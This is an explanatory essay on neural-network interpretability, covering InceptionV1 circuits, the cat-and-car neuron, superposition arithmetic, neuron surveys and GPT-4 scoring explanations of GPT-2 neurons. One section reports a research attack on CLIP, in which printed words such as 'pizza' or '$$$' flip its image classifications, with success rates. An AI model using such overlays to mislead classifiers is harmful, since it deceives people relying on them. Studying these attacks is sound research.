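The network detects dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. In the last step, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases". The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

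A small calculation shows the effect of the inhibition. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place, and suppose each pathway subtracts the other's evidence:

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

combined = left + right

If l is 8 and r is 1, or the reverse, the combined activation is 7. If both are 8, it is zero. In this simplified version, the last neuron responds to either orientation alone but not to both together, which is an exclusive or (XOR). The team wrote only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. Parts of the head also connect more directly to the later detectors, bypassing the two pathways.

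The positions of the weights fit this explanation. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the regions of positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts can be at the same point.

The circuit is evidence for the kind of object detector that many researchers doubted. Its last neuron responds to two images of dog heads that share few pixels, and the weights show how the network combines the two cases. The team distinguished neurons like this, which respond to several cases of one thing, from polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. That distinction depends on a person's judgement about what is related.

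### Testing a circuit by editing it

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability lacked an agreed way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. The team proposed the standard of natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a particular network. Claims about circuits suit this standard because researchers can test them by editing the weights. If a circuit is small enough, they could work out the result of an edit mathematically.

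Olah's slides from 2020 give the clearest example. When the team removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This error is expected if the neuron detects heads and necks facing right. Removing a neuron that only detected fur would have been unlikely to cause an error tied to one direction.

Removing a neuron tests what the neuron is for, but not every part of the explanation. To check that the two pathways inhibit each other, for example, someone could set only the negative weights between them to zero. If the explanation is right, the left-facing detectors should then respond more to heads facing right. The team had promised an article that would analyse the dog circuit in depth and test their theory by editing its weights, but Distill's list of articles in the series doesn't include one. They tested the curve circuit far more thoroughly,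 by rebuilding it from scratch. This showed that claims about circuits can be tested in this way, but the team carried out the full programme for only one family of neurons.

### Small weights, chosen examples and scale

The team generally looked at the largest weights and left a long tail of small ones unexamined. Many small weights can together have as much effect as a few large ones. If every input is 1, 2,000 weights of 0.005 add 10 to a neuron's total, the same as twenty weights of 0.5. Voss and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights, and that polysemantic neurons suggest it could be important. They hoped that networks trained to have fewer connections would avoid the problem, but weren't sure that findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones. The handmade circuit suggests that the small weights aren't needed to detect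 a curve, though they could still do something else in the original network.

The examples were also unusually favourable. Curves are a simple feature, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged choosing curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to illustrate the symmetry. That is reasonable for teaching, but the diagrams don't show how tidy a typical circuit is. Olah and colleagues also warned that the rotated copies may have small exceptions, which someone who treats the whole family as identical would miss. The high-low frequency detectors partly answer the objection, because the team had not expected to find them. But like the curve detectors, they are in an early layer and come in rotated copies, and such families become less prominent in the middle of the network.

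Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, calls the work on curves a "gold standard" but warns that many of its techniques won't generalise. This is partly because a researcher can draw a curve, turn it by ten degrees and recognise its shape in a grid of weights, but none of these steps has an obvious equivalent for a neuron that responds to words.

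Even if every circuit were as clear as this one, there would be far too many to study the same way. The ten curve detectors are about a thousandth of the neurons in InceptionV1, and studying them took months. Olah wrote in his slides that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully explain one. Distill described the series as early-stage exploratory research. Researchers still only hoped to build up from small circuits to claims about a whole model.

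Later researchers have automated part of the process. Andrade's *Isolating sparse category computing circuits* (2025) extracted one circuit for each category that an image network recognises by progressively removing parts of the network until a score for that category fell below a threshold. On new ImageNet images, the extracted circuits had an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. The method makes it much quicker to find the parts of a network that matter for a category, but a person or another program still has to work out what the remaining neurons detect before the weights between them can be interpreted.

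## The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit, as read in 2020 and in 2026

The OpenAI team also found neurons in InceptionV1 that nobody could describe in a single phrase. The two standard examples of this problem are a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and a car detector that passes its signal mainly to neurons that seem to detect dogs. Cammarata now interprets both differently.

### Neuron 4e:55 as published

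The cat-and-car neuron is unit 55 in layer 4e. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described it as responding to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Several images were optimized for the neuron at once, using a term that favours differences between them, and they showed cats, foxes and cars.

Olah and colleagues gave a slightly different list in 2020: cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They ruled out the possibility that the neuron detects something cat faces and cars have in common, because the optimized images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

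The new list left out foxes and added legs. People made both lists by looking at a small number of pictures and naming what they saw. The essay's firmest statement about 4e:55, that it was not responding to a shared feature, relied on the same kind of picture. The team had tested the curve detectors with drawn shapes and read their incoming weights, but the essay offered no such evidence for 4e:55, which left this statement among its least tested.

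### Polysemantic neurons and the 25 connections

The essay's glossary defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to several unrelated latent variables, which are underlying properties of a scene, such as whether it contains a cat. A pure feature responds to only one. As with the neuron for dog heads facing either way, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether the things it responds to are related. Olah and colleagues gave no rule for deciding whether cat faces and car fronts are related.

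The label matters because polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. Suppose a wheel detector has a weight of 1.5 to a car detector. That number has one meaning, which is that wheels are evidence for cars. Now suppose the earlier neuron responds to five unrelated things and the later neuron to five others. There is still only one weight, but it links each of the five earlier meanings to each of the five later ones:

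5 earlier meanings × 5 later meanings = 25 connections

Perhaps only two of these 25 connections are useful to the network, and the other 23 are side effects that other weights have to cancel. The weight of 1.5 doesn't show which are useful, and a researcher can't remove one connection to test it, because changing the weight changes all 25. With a third such neuron in the chain, there are 125 routes to consider.

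Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for their programme. They hoped someone could "unfold" a network to give each meaning its own neuron, or train networks without the problem. But if 4e:55 detects a single shape, there is nothing to unfold, and a weight from it to a later neuron would show how much that shape counts for or against whatever the later neuron detects.

### The car circuit as published

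The car circuit seemed to explain where polysemantic neurons come from. One neuron in layer 4c, which Olah and colleagues regarded as pure, detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. It excited several neurons in the next layer, 4d, that seemed to be mainly for other things, particularly dogs. The researchers might have expected it to feed another car detector there instead.

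Other mixtures also begin at roughly this point in the network. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* lists detectors for wheels and for dogs on leashes in layer 4c, and layer 4d is the first where it notes neurons that react to several unrelated concepts.

The network had a pure car neuron and then apparently mixed its signal with something else. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, a neuron that responded to both might just mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Because the pure neuron came first, Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and that the network mixes features to save neurons for more important tasks. They called this superposition.

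The argument has three parts: the car signal spreads over several neurons, those neurons are really for something unrelated, and a later layer can separate the signals again. The essay showed the first part in the weights. The second depended on the team's labelling of those neurons as dog detectors. For the third, the essay gave no weights and stated only that the network could accurately retrieve the dog feature later, as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

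### How a layer could hold more features than it has neurons

Superposition now means, more exactly, that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and keeping the directions nearly independent. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which a network stores extra features in directions that are almost at right angles.

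Polysemanticity is an observation about one neuron, while superposition is a possible explanation that concerns a whole layer. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that outputs the evidence for a cat plus the evidence for a car, and one that outputs only the evidence for a cat. The first neuron is polysemantic, but the layer has only two features for its two neurons, and a later neuron can recover the evidence for a car exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first.

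To see how superposition could work, suppose a network has no neuron to spare for cars and spreads the car feature equally over some dog neurons. Researchers usually give a direction a length of 1, which means that the squares of its weights add up to 1. Over n neurons, each weight is then:

weight on each neuron = 1 / √n

With four neurons, each weight is 0.5, and a car raises the activation of each by 0.5. A later neuron can detect the car by using the same weights. It gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from each of the four neurons, for a total of 1. If there is no car but a dog fully activates one of the four neurons, the later neuron gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a false signal called interference.

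With 16 neurons, each weight is 0.25. A car still produces a total of 1, because 16 × 0.25 × 0.25 is 1, but one active dog neuron now produces only 0.25. The later neuron can remove this small signal with a threshold. If its constant is −0.3, the ReLU sets any total below 0.3 to zero:

| | Car spread over 4 neurons | Car spread over 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each neuron | 0.5 | 0.25 |
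| Total for a car | 1 | 1 |
| Total for one fully active dog neuron | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Output for a car, after the threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Output for the dog neuron, after the threshold | 0.2 | 0 |

Dog detection is protected in the same way, because a car adds only 0.25 to each of the 16 dog neurons and the neurons that detect dogs can have their own thresholds.

Many features can share neurons like this. From 16 neurons, we can choose 20 groups of four so that no two groups share more than one neuron. If each group represents a feature, with a weight of 0.5 on each of its neurons, any two of the 20 features overlap by at most 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Olah and colleagues noted that a space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

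The trick works only if few of the neurons are active at once. Two active dog neurons among the 16 produce a total of 0.5, which passes the threshold, and four produce 1, the same as a car. Linsefors argues that such interference would create too much noise if a network used superposition everywhere. She expects superposition in the running total that a language model carries from layer to layer, but not in the neurons.

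The same sums raise a problem for the 2020 account of the car circuit. Dog detectors tend to be active together, because one photograph of a dog contains a snout, fur and ears. If a dog fully activates all 16 neurons, the total is 4, and the later neuron responds to the dog far more strongly than to a car. Spreading the car feature over neurons that are rarely active together would work better. The network could also subtract other evidence of a dog before detecting the car, but the essay did not show that InceptionV1 does this.

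### The 2026 reading of 4e:55

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata says the standard examples of both polysemanticity and superposition in image models were errors. Under the new explanation, summarized in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone gives a fuller account in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. According to the article, the neuron produces positive values for V-shaped outlines of any kind, such as the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame, the tapering front of a car, and the jets of water from a fireboat. It produces negative values for round things, such as round faces, balls and wheels. Cammarata calls these two sides of a neuron its poles and judges each one separately.

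The flames and fireboats are the most persuasive evidence for the V shape. Almost any two things have some property in common, so it is easy to find one for cats and cars after the fact. The V shape is more convincing if it also predicts responses to things nobody had listed, such as fireboats. It also fits the foxes of 2017. It is less clear how it fits the cat legs of 2020, which are missing from Leiphone's examples.

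The negative pole is useful but limited evidence. Because of the ReLU, a ball that gives 4e:55 a total of −8 has the same effect on later layers as a blank wall that gives it a total of 0, so the neuron's output can't indicate that something is round. But the negative totals do show what inhibits the neuron, as they did for the curve detector 3b:379. If round outlines consistently inhibit 4e:55, that suggests it measures how pointed an outline is. There would be no particular reason for round things to inhibit a neuron that merely combined cats and cars.

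Leiphone's article sometimes claims more than either essay does. It says 4e:55 was taken to mean that the underlying logic of the whole network could not be interpreted, whereas Olah and colleagues thought neurons were typically understandable and presented this one as an exception. It also says the reversal overturns a ten-year-old conclusion, although the first description of the neuron dates from November 2017. Cammarata himself calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis.

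### How optimized images could mislead

If the neuron detects a V shape, the eyes, whiskers and fur in its optimized images need another explanation. Cammarata attributes much of the problem to weak tools. Leiphone describes it as a form of reward hacking, in which the optimization finds a shortcut to a high activation. The training set has so many pictures of cats and dogs that animal features appear in the images even if the neuron mainly detects something else.

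To see how this could happen, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from a detector for some shape and a weight of only 0.1 from each of 20 detectors for parts of dogs. The network might well have that many dog-part detectors, because it has to tell many breeds apart.

| Image | Input from the shape | Input from dog parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an object with the shape | 5 | 0 | 5 |
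| Photograph of a dog with the shape, with three dog parts at 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Optimized image, with all detectors at 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In the photographs, nearly all of the activation comes from the shape. But optimization can fill an image with snouts, ears and fur until every dog detector is highly active, which no photograph would do. Dog parts then contribute two thirds of the total activation, and a person looking at the image would call this a dog neuron.

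The starting point matters too, because each step builds on the one before. If the first faint patterns look slightly like a dog, the next step makes them look more like one. Leiphone calls this falling into a "dog basin" that the process can't leave, even if a different kind of image would also activate the neuron strongly.

*Feature Visualization* had already described some of these weaknesses. It noted that changing how the program represents the image can change which basin it ends up in, and that the term that favours varied images could introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Olah and colleagues later cited a cat's eyes as evidence that 4e:55 does not detect a shared shape. They may have been right, but the method was known to add eyes by mistake.

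According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team responded by adjusting the method's settings so that the optimized image had to activate the network along the same path as real photographs do. This should remove patterns that never occur in photographs. But *Feature Visualization*, which placed methods on a scale from unconstrained optimization to simply choosing photographs, noted that realistic images carry a greater risk of showing things that only happen to accompany the cause of the activation. The new images are probably easier to recognise, but they are a less independent check on what the photographs suggest.

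The bias gives a reason to doubt the 2020 description, but none of this shows that the animal features were false. In the made-up example, dog parts do excite the neuron, though weakly. The V shape needs separate evidence.

### The 2026 reading of the car circuit

For the car circuit, Leiphone says the supposed dog neurons in layer 4d detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera. Dogs are often photographed looking into the lens, so a neuron that detects this pose would respond to many dogs, and an image optimized to activate it would be full of them. On this account, the car neuron in 4c excites these neurons because a car seen from the front is also symmetrical and faces the camera, and they then pass the information on to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

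Cammarata writes that he and Olah had found ordinary generalization and composition. They had thought the car was hidden in the circuit for later neurons to read back out, but he writes that "nothing reads that combination".

These two statements may seem to conflict, since later car circuits do take input from the pose neurons. The difference is in what they use the input for. Suppose a later car neuron receives activations from a pose neuron P, a wheel neuron W and a fur neuron F:

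car = max(0, P + W − F − 1)

| Image | P | W | F | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car facing the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog facing the camera | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel on its own, seen from an angle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pose neuron helps detect the car here without containing a hidden car signal. Its activation means the same thing for a dog as for a car, and the later neuron combines it with the other evidence. In superposition, each of the 16 dog neurons would instead have a small extra activation that meant nothing by itself, and only a neuron that added these activations in the right proportions could detect the car.

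InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, so any information about cars in the later layers has to pass through 4d. If 4d has no car detector, some combination of its neurons must carry that information. Composition could reasonably explain this, because neurons for wheels, windows and pose could together identify a car. But it also makes it harder to show that nothing uses the car signal in the pose neurons, because a later car neuron might have positive weights from many of them whether it uses them for pose or for that signal.

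Cars seen from the side are another possible problem for the pose reading. The neuron in 4c detects wheels below windows, and a car seen from the side fits that pattern. If the neuron responds to such cars, its positive weights will excite the pose neurons even though the car isn't facing the camera. Other inputs could cancel this, and someone could check whether they do.

### The seven tests applied to both readings

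The seven arguments for the curve detectors can also serve as tests of the new readings. This is how far each reading gets with them, going by Leiphone's description of the work:

| Test | V shape in 4e:55 | Pose in the 4d neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | New images with adjusted settings | Criticism of the old images |
| Photographs | Foxes, flames and water jets, with round objects at the negative pole | Cars and dogs facing the camera |
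| Drawn or modelled shapes | None described | None described |
| Gradual rotation | None described | None described |
| Weights coming in | None described | Tracing of gradients through the circuit |
| Use by later neurons | None described | Signal followed into car and dog circuits |
| Handmade copy | None described | None described |

The car circuit has undergone more demanding tests than the cat-and-car neuron. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients, which measure how much a small change in one neuron would affect another, and to remove parts of the circuit to see the effect. These are the right kinds of experiment because they test the circuit itself as well as the pictures. But the article gives no figures for them, such as how much the response to cars fell when the team removed the pose neurons. Cammarata's summary of the result is that nothing reads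 the combination, but showing this would require a search through all the later neurons that could read it.

Most of the evidence for the V shape, like the 2020 evidence against it, consists of optimized images and a person's description of what they have in common. The new images may well be better, but "cats and cars" and "V shapes" are both judgements that experienced researchers made about images.

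Drawn shapes would be the cheapest way to decide the matter. Because cats and cars differ from V shapes in known ways, someone could make images that have one property without the other:

| Test image | Activation if the neuron detects V shapes | Activation if it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain drawn V | High | Low |
| Tapering flame | High | Low |
| Cat's eyes and whiskers on a round outline | Low | High |
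| Front of a car with a rounded outline | Low | High |

The size of the response matters as well as its direction. If a plain V excited 4e:55 as strongly as drawn curves excited 3b:379, it would be hard to argue that the neuron has nothing to do with V shapes. If the V produced only a third of the activation that a cat's face does, the explanation would need to include the eyes and whiskers as well as the shape. The experimenters could also vary the angle of the V and turn it upside down to find out which versions excite the neuron.

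"V shape" may be too broad a label. Collars, tents, mountains and open books all contain one. If the neuron ignored most of these, it would need a narrower label, which might turn out to be just a list of the things it responds to. To check, a person could mark the V shapes in several hundred photographs without seeing the activations, as Cammarata did with curves, and then compare the marks with the activations.

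The weights could settle the question even if the pictures did not. If the mixture account is right, 4e:55 should take input from cat detectors and, separately, from car detectors. If the V account is right, it should take most of its input from neurons that detect edges or surfaces meeting at a point. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a car both produce an activation of 8. If setting the weights from the cat detectors to zero reduces the cat's activation to 1 and leaves the car's at 8, cats and cars activate the neuron by separate routes and it is a mixture, even if all the objects that activate it most strongly are pointed. If removing the inputs for pointed shapes reduces both activations to 2, the two responses have a common cause.

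Three-dimensional models could be used to test the pose neurons, as the drawn curves were used for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues had suggested using one to produce dog heads from different angles. An experimenter could turn a model dog from front to side, then do the same with a car and an unrelated object such as an owl or a teapot. If the neurons detect pose, they should respond to all of these from the front and to none from the side. If they are dog neurons with a little car signal added, they should respond to the dog from most angles, weakly to the car, and hardly at all to the owl.

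A mixed result is quite possible in both cases. Cammarata's broader explanation, recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts with one pattern and grows to cover related ones step by step. Such a neuron might have responded first to pointed outlines and later to whiskers as well, because cats have both. It would then have both a common theme and several separate causes, and whether to call it polysemantic would be a matter of taste. In their later work on language models, Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this argument by judging a neuron mainly by the circuits it belongs to, and less by whether the things that activate it seem alike. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

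### A single published circuit

Even if the 2020 reading of the car circuit were correct, it would be only one example. Cammarata says the team showed no other circuit like it and he never saw another. To his knowledge, nobody has since published a second with the right shape.

That is hard to reconcile with how Olah and colleagues presented it. They listed superposition as a circuit motif, alongside rotated copies and the joining of left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and said they had seen the same patterns "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models. They supported the claim about rotated copies with a whole article of examples, but for superposition they had only the car detector. Olah may have seen other examples that Cammarata did not. Polysemantic neurons were common in the later layers, but a neuron that responds to several things doesn't by itself show that the network has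 spread a feature across several neurons and can recover it.

The lack of a second circuit is weaker evidence against superposition than it might appear, because finding one requires tracing a feature through at least three layers and identifying the neurons at each step. This is slow work that few people did after 2021. But the lack does mean that the example was given far more weight than one circuit with an untested final step could justify. Anyone defending the original reading could start by testing that step, which would require finding a later neuron in InceptionV1 that recovers the car from a combination of the supposed dog neurons and stops responding to cars when that combination is removed.

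## Surveys of how many neurons researchers could explain

Some neurons in InceptionV1, such as the curve detectors, are easy to explain, and others, such as the cat-and-car neuron, are not. Between 2020 and 2023, Cammarata took part in three surveys that help show how common each kind is. The researchers could sort most neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into recognisable families. In CLIP, a model of images and text, they judged 76% of a small sample of neurons interpretable, but only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL passed their test. They used a different test in each survey, which may explain much of the gap.

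### The catalogue of early neurons

In April 2020 the OpenAI team published a catalogue of the first five layers of InceptionV1. It grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. These layers have 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the total. The team sorted them into families using optimized images, dataset examples, and the weights into and out of each neuron.

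| Layer | Neurons | Examples of what they detect |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges, contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of their exact position, colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 25% of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 3a | 256 | Changes from fine detail to smoothness (15 neurons), small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 3b | 480 | Object boundaries, curves (10 neurons), spirals, parting fur, rough versions of heads |

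For some families, the weights explain the behaviour almost completely. Neurons in 3a that detect black and white have large negative weights from colour detectors and few other large weights. A simplified version might be:

activation = max(0, 5 − 2 × red − 2 × blue)

The neuron outputs 5 for a grey patch and zero for a patch that activates the red detector at 3. It detects black and white by ruling out colours.

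The team usually assigned neurons to families on much less evidence than this. They wrote whole articles about a few neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. They suspected that some families were real groupings in the network and called others categories of convenience. A family's name could also be misleading. The triangle detectors do respond to triangles, but later neurons often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once, or to help find the outline of a convex object.

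Unexplained neurons were most noticeable in layer 3b. Many were too complex to describe as a simple shape or texture but not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be early steps toward detecting animal parts but still responded to many other things. The catalogue covers all 1,056 neurons but doesn't explain them all. A percentage of neurons explained would mean little, because the evidence for a label ranged from months of study to a quick look.

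The team also compared its labels with those from Network Dissection, an automatic method that matches each neuron to the closest concept on a fixed list, so it can't give the right label if that label isn't on the list. In layer 3b, the method often matched what looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors to objects that a layer so close to the input was unlikely to detect. It matched neuron 372 most closely to cats, but the team thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left.

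### The last layer of InceptionV1

Cammarata recalls that the last layer, by contrast, seemed so full of arbitrary mixtures that it wasn't clear how to study it, and that almost none of its neurons were easily interpretable. His account dates from 2026 and gives no sample size or written criterion, so it is much weaker evidence than a published survey. But he spent years looking at these neurons, and thought at the time that they were a serious problem for his own research.

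The last layer has 1,024 neurons, almost as many as the five early layers together, so a survey's result can depend heavily on which layers it covers. If people could explain 90% of the early neurons and 2% of those in the last layer, a survey of both would give about 47%, far from the rate for either group.

In the catalogue, the edge and colour detectors in InceptionV1's first layer were less tidy than those in other image models. The team suspected that training signals had not reached this layer well, since InceptionV1 was older than several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Cammarata later tested a similar idea on the late layers by retraining the network.

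### People, places and emotions in CLIP

CLIP has one half that processes images and another that processes text. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training adjusts both halves so that an image matches its own caption better than it matches other captions. CLIP can then classify a new image by choosing the written label that matches it best, even without training on that set of labels.

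In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image half of CLIP and found neurons that responded to the same person or idea in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". By comparison, a face detector in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

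The CLIP neurons resemble some that neuroscientists described in the human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Cammarata suggested this comparison, which framed the article.

For the survey itself, the researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and they could not yet interpret the other 6%. That is 38, 9 and 3 neurons. The mid-sized CLIP model they studied most closely has about 2,560 neurons in this layer, so they gave a margin of error:

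1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.12

The true share of interpretable neurons is therefore probably between 64% and 88%. This range accounts for the chance that the 50 neurons chosen were unrepresentative, but not for the chance that someone else would have classified them differently.

Even the low end is far above "almost none". Both findings are about a last layer, so depth alone can't explain why neurons are unreadable. CLIP has a different architecture from InceptionV1 and was trained on far more images, with captions instead of 1,000 fixed categories. Any of these might explain the difference, and the survey could not separate their effects.

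The researchers studied a few neurons much more closely. They collected about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, spread evenly from its most negative to its most positive activations, and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. People who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less strongly.

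The most negative totals, before the ReLU removed them, came from images of things like rap musicians, video games and symbols of black and gay rights. Only four images were about black and gay rights, so the researchers searched the web for twenty more without looking at the activations first. These reliably gave totals about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Goh and colleagues credit Cammarata with labelling more than 1,500 images for the article and discovering that negative totals are often interpretable. He built on this in 2026 by judging each neuron pole separately.

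Another neuron is an example of why it is hard to say what counts as a single function. It activated most strongly for East African flags, country names and similar symbols, but at medium activations it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Cammarata and his colleagues had not seen such a clear change in response in any other neuron they had studied closely. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most strongly would label it a neuron for a region and miss what it usually responds to. The label matters because a neuron that responds to ethnicity could contribute to biased classifications.

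The survey's figure of 18% for polysemantic neurons also depended on judgement. The researchers did not count a neuron as polysemantic if they thought its different images had something in common. They usually used optimized images to decide, and they still cited the cat-and-car neuron as a case this method had settled.

Researchers studying CLIP noticed that its polysemantic neurons often had "suspicious links" between their meanings. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers called such neurons conjoined and suggested that they might start from a superficial overlap and then grow outward in several directions, although they had not ruled out coincidence. Cammarata later developed this idea into recursive generalization.

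A neuron can be readable and still account for only part of a concept. CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises through combinations of neurons, without a dedicated neuron for each person. It represents emotions this way too. *Jealous*, for example, is roughly a neuron for success plus one for grumpiness. To check such combinations, the researchers showed the model a blank image, raised the activation of the most important neuron by hand, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This is a stronger test than looking at pictures because it shows that the neuron affects the output.

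### Changing a classification with a written label

If the same neurons respond to objects and to words, writing a word on an object might change how CLIP classifies it. The researchers first tried this with handwritten labels on household items, and it often worked. They then added text to images automatically, printing a word at the same eight positions on each image. CLIP correctly classified a photograph of a chihuahua, but with the word "pizza" written across the photograph, it chose "pizza" with a probability of 83.7%.

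To measure how often this works, they used 1,000 ImageNet images and counted a success only when the label changed the top classification to the intended one. Some of the results were:

| Intended classification | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
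| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The piggy bank attack is the most interesting for the question of black boxes because studying a neuron helped the researchers predict a mistake by the whole model, which most of the work on InceptionV1 had not attempted. They had found a neuron that responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs, so they predicted that adding dollar signs to unrelated photographs would make CLIP classify them as piggy banks. It did in more than a third of cases. They found the attacks for waste containers and Siamese cats in the same way.

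But the researchers didn't develop the attack only by studying neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed it after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. The researchers also found several of the attack words, including "pizza" and "shark", by trying the names of ImageNet categories one by one. Someone who knew only that CLIP could recognize written words might have guessed that "pizza" would work. The dollar signs are better evidence that the researchers learned something new from the neurons.

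### Explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4

Looking at neurons by hand was already slow for image models, and language models have far more neurons. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. At five minutes per neuron, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 12 years to look at them all.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain neurons. Cammarata had the initial idea and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised the method for scoring the explanations.

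A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has one activation for each token. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation for every token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some other passages without their activations. It predicts the activation for each token, which the researchers call simulation.
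3. A program compares the simulated activations with the real ones and calculates a score.

The score is usually a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here s is the simulated activation for a token, a is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the simulated and real activations match perfectly apart from scale, and a score around 0 means they are unrelated.

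Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as responding to "names of cities", and the test passage is "trains from Paris to Rome". The simulated activations average 4, and the real ones average 3.

| Token | Simulated | Real | s − s̄ | a − ā | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trains | 0 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 12 |
| from | 0 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 12 |
| Paris | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| to | 0 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 12 |
| Rome | 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

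The products add up to 90. The squared differences add up to 120 for the simulated activations and 80 for the real ones, so the score is 90 / √(120 × 80), or about 0.92. The explanation is good but not perfect, because the neuron responds to Rome only half as strongly as to Paris.

Correlation doesn't show whether the neuron affects the model's output as the explanation implies. The researchers had a better measure for this, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed:

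ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the average activation)

If replacing the activations with their average changes the predictions by 0.10, and replacing them with simulated activations changes the predictions by 0.04, the ablation score is 0.6. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers mostly used correlation instead, after finding it a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people tended to prefer explanations with higher scores.

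### Where the 1.7% comes from

Most explanations scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the project's data, reports an average score of 0.15 and notes that scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but adds that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

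In his 2026 essay, Cammarata instead writes that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That is about 5,200 neurons, so the cutoff must have been lower than 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is better than roughly 98.5% of neurons, so the cutoff for 1.7% is slightly lower than that, almost certainly 0.7.

At a correlation of 0.7, the simulation accounts for 0.7², or about half, of the variation in the real activations. A neuron with a score of 0.69 would count as unexplained even though its explanation is almost as good as one that scores 0.7. Readers can easily confuse the 1.7% with the roughly 1,700 neurons that score at least 0.8, which are 0.6% of the total.

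The passages used for scoring made the measure generous. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random set of passages may contain few strong activations. The researchers therefore also calculated a "top-and-random" score, which combines the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with some random ones. This score is usually higher, partly because strong activations are easier to explain, so even fewer neurons would have passed with random passages alone.

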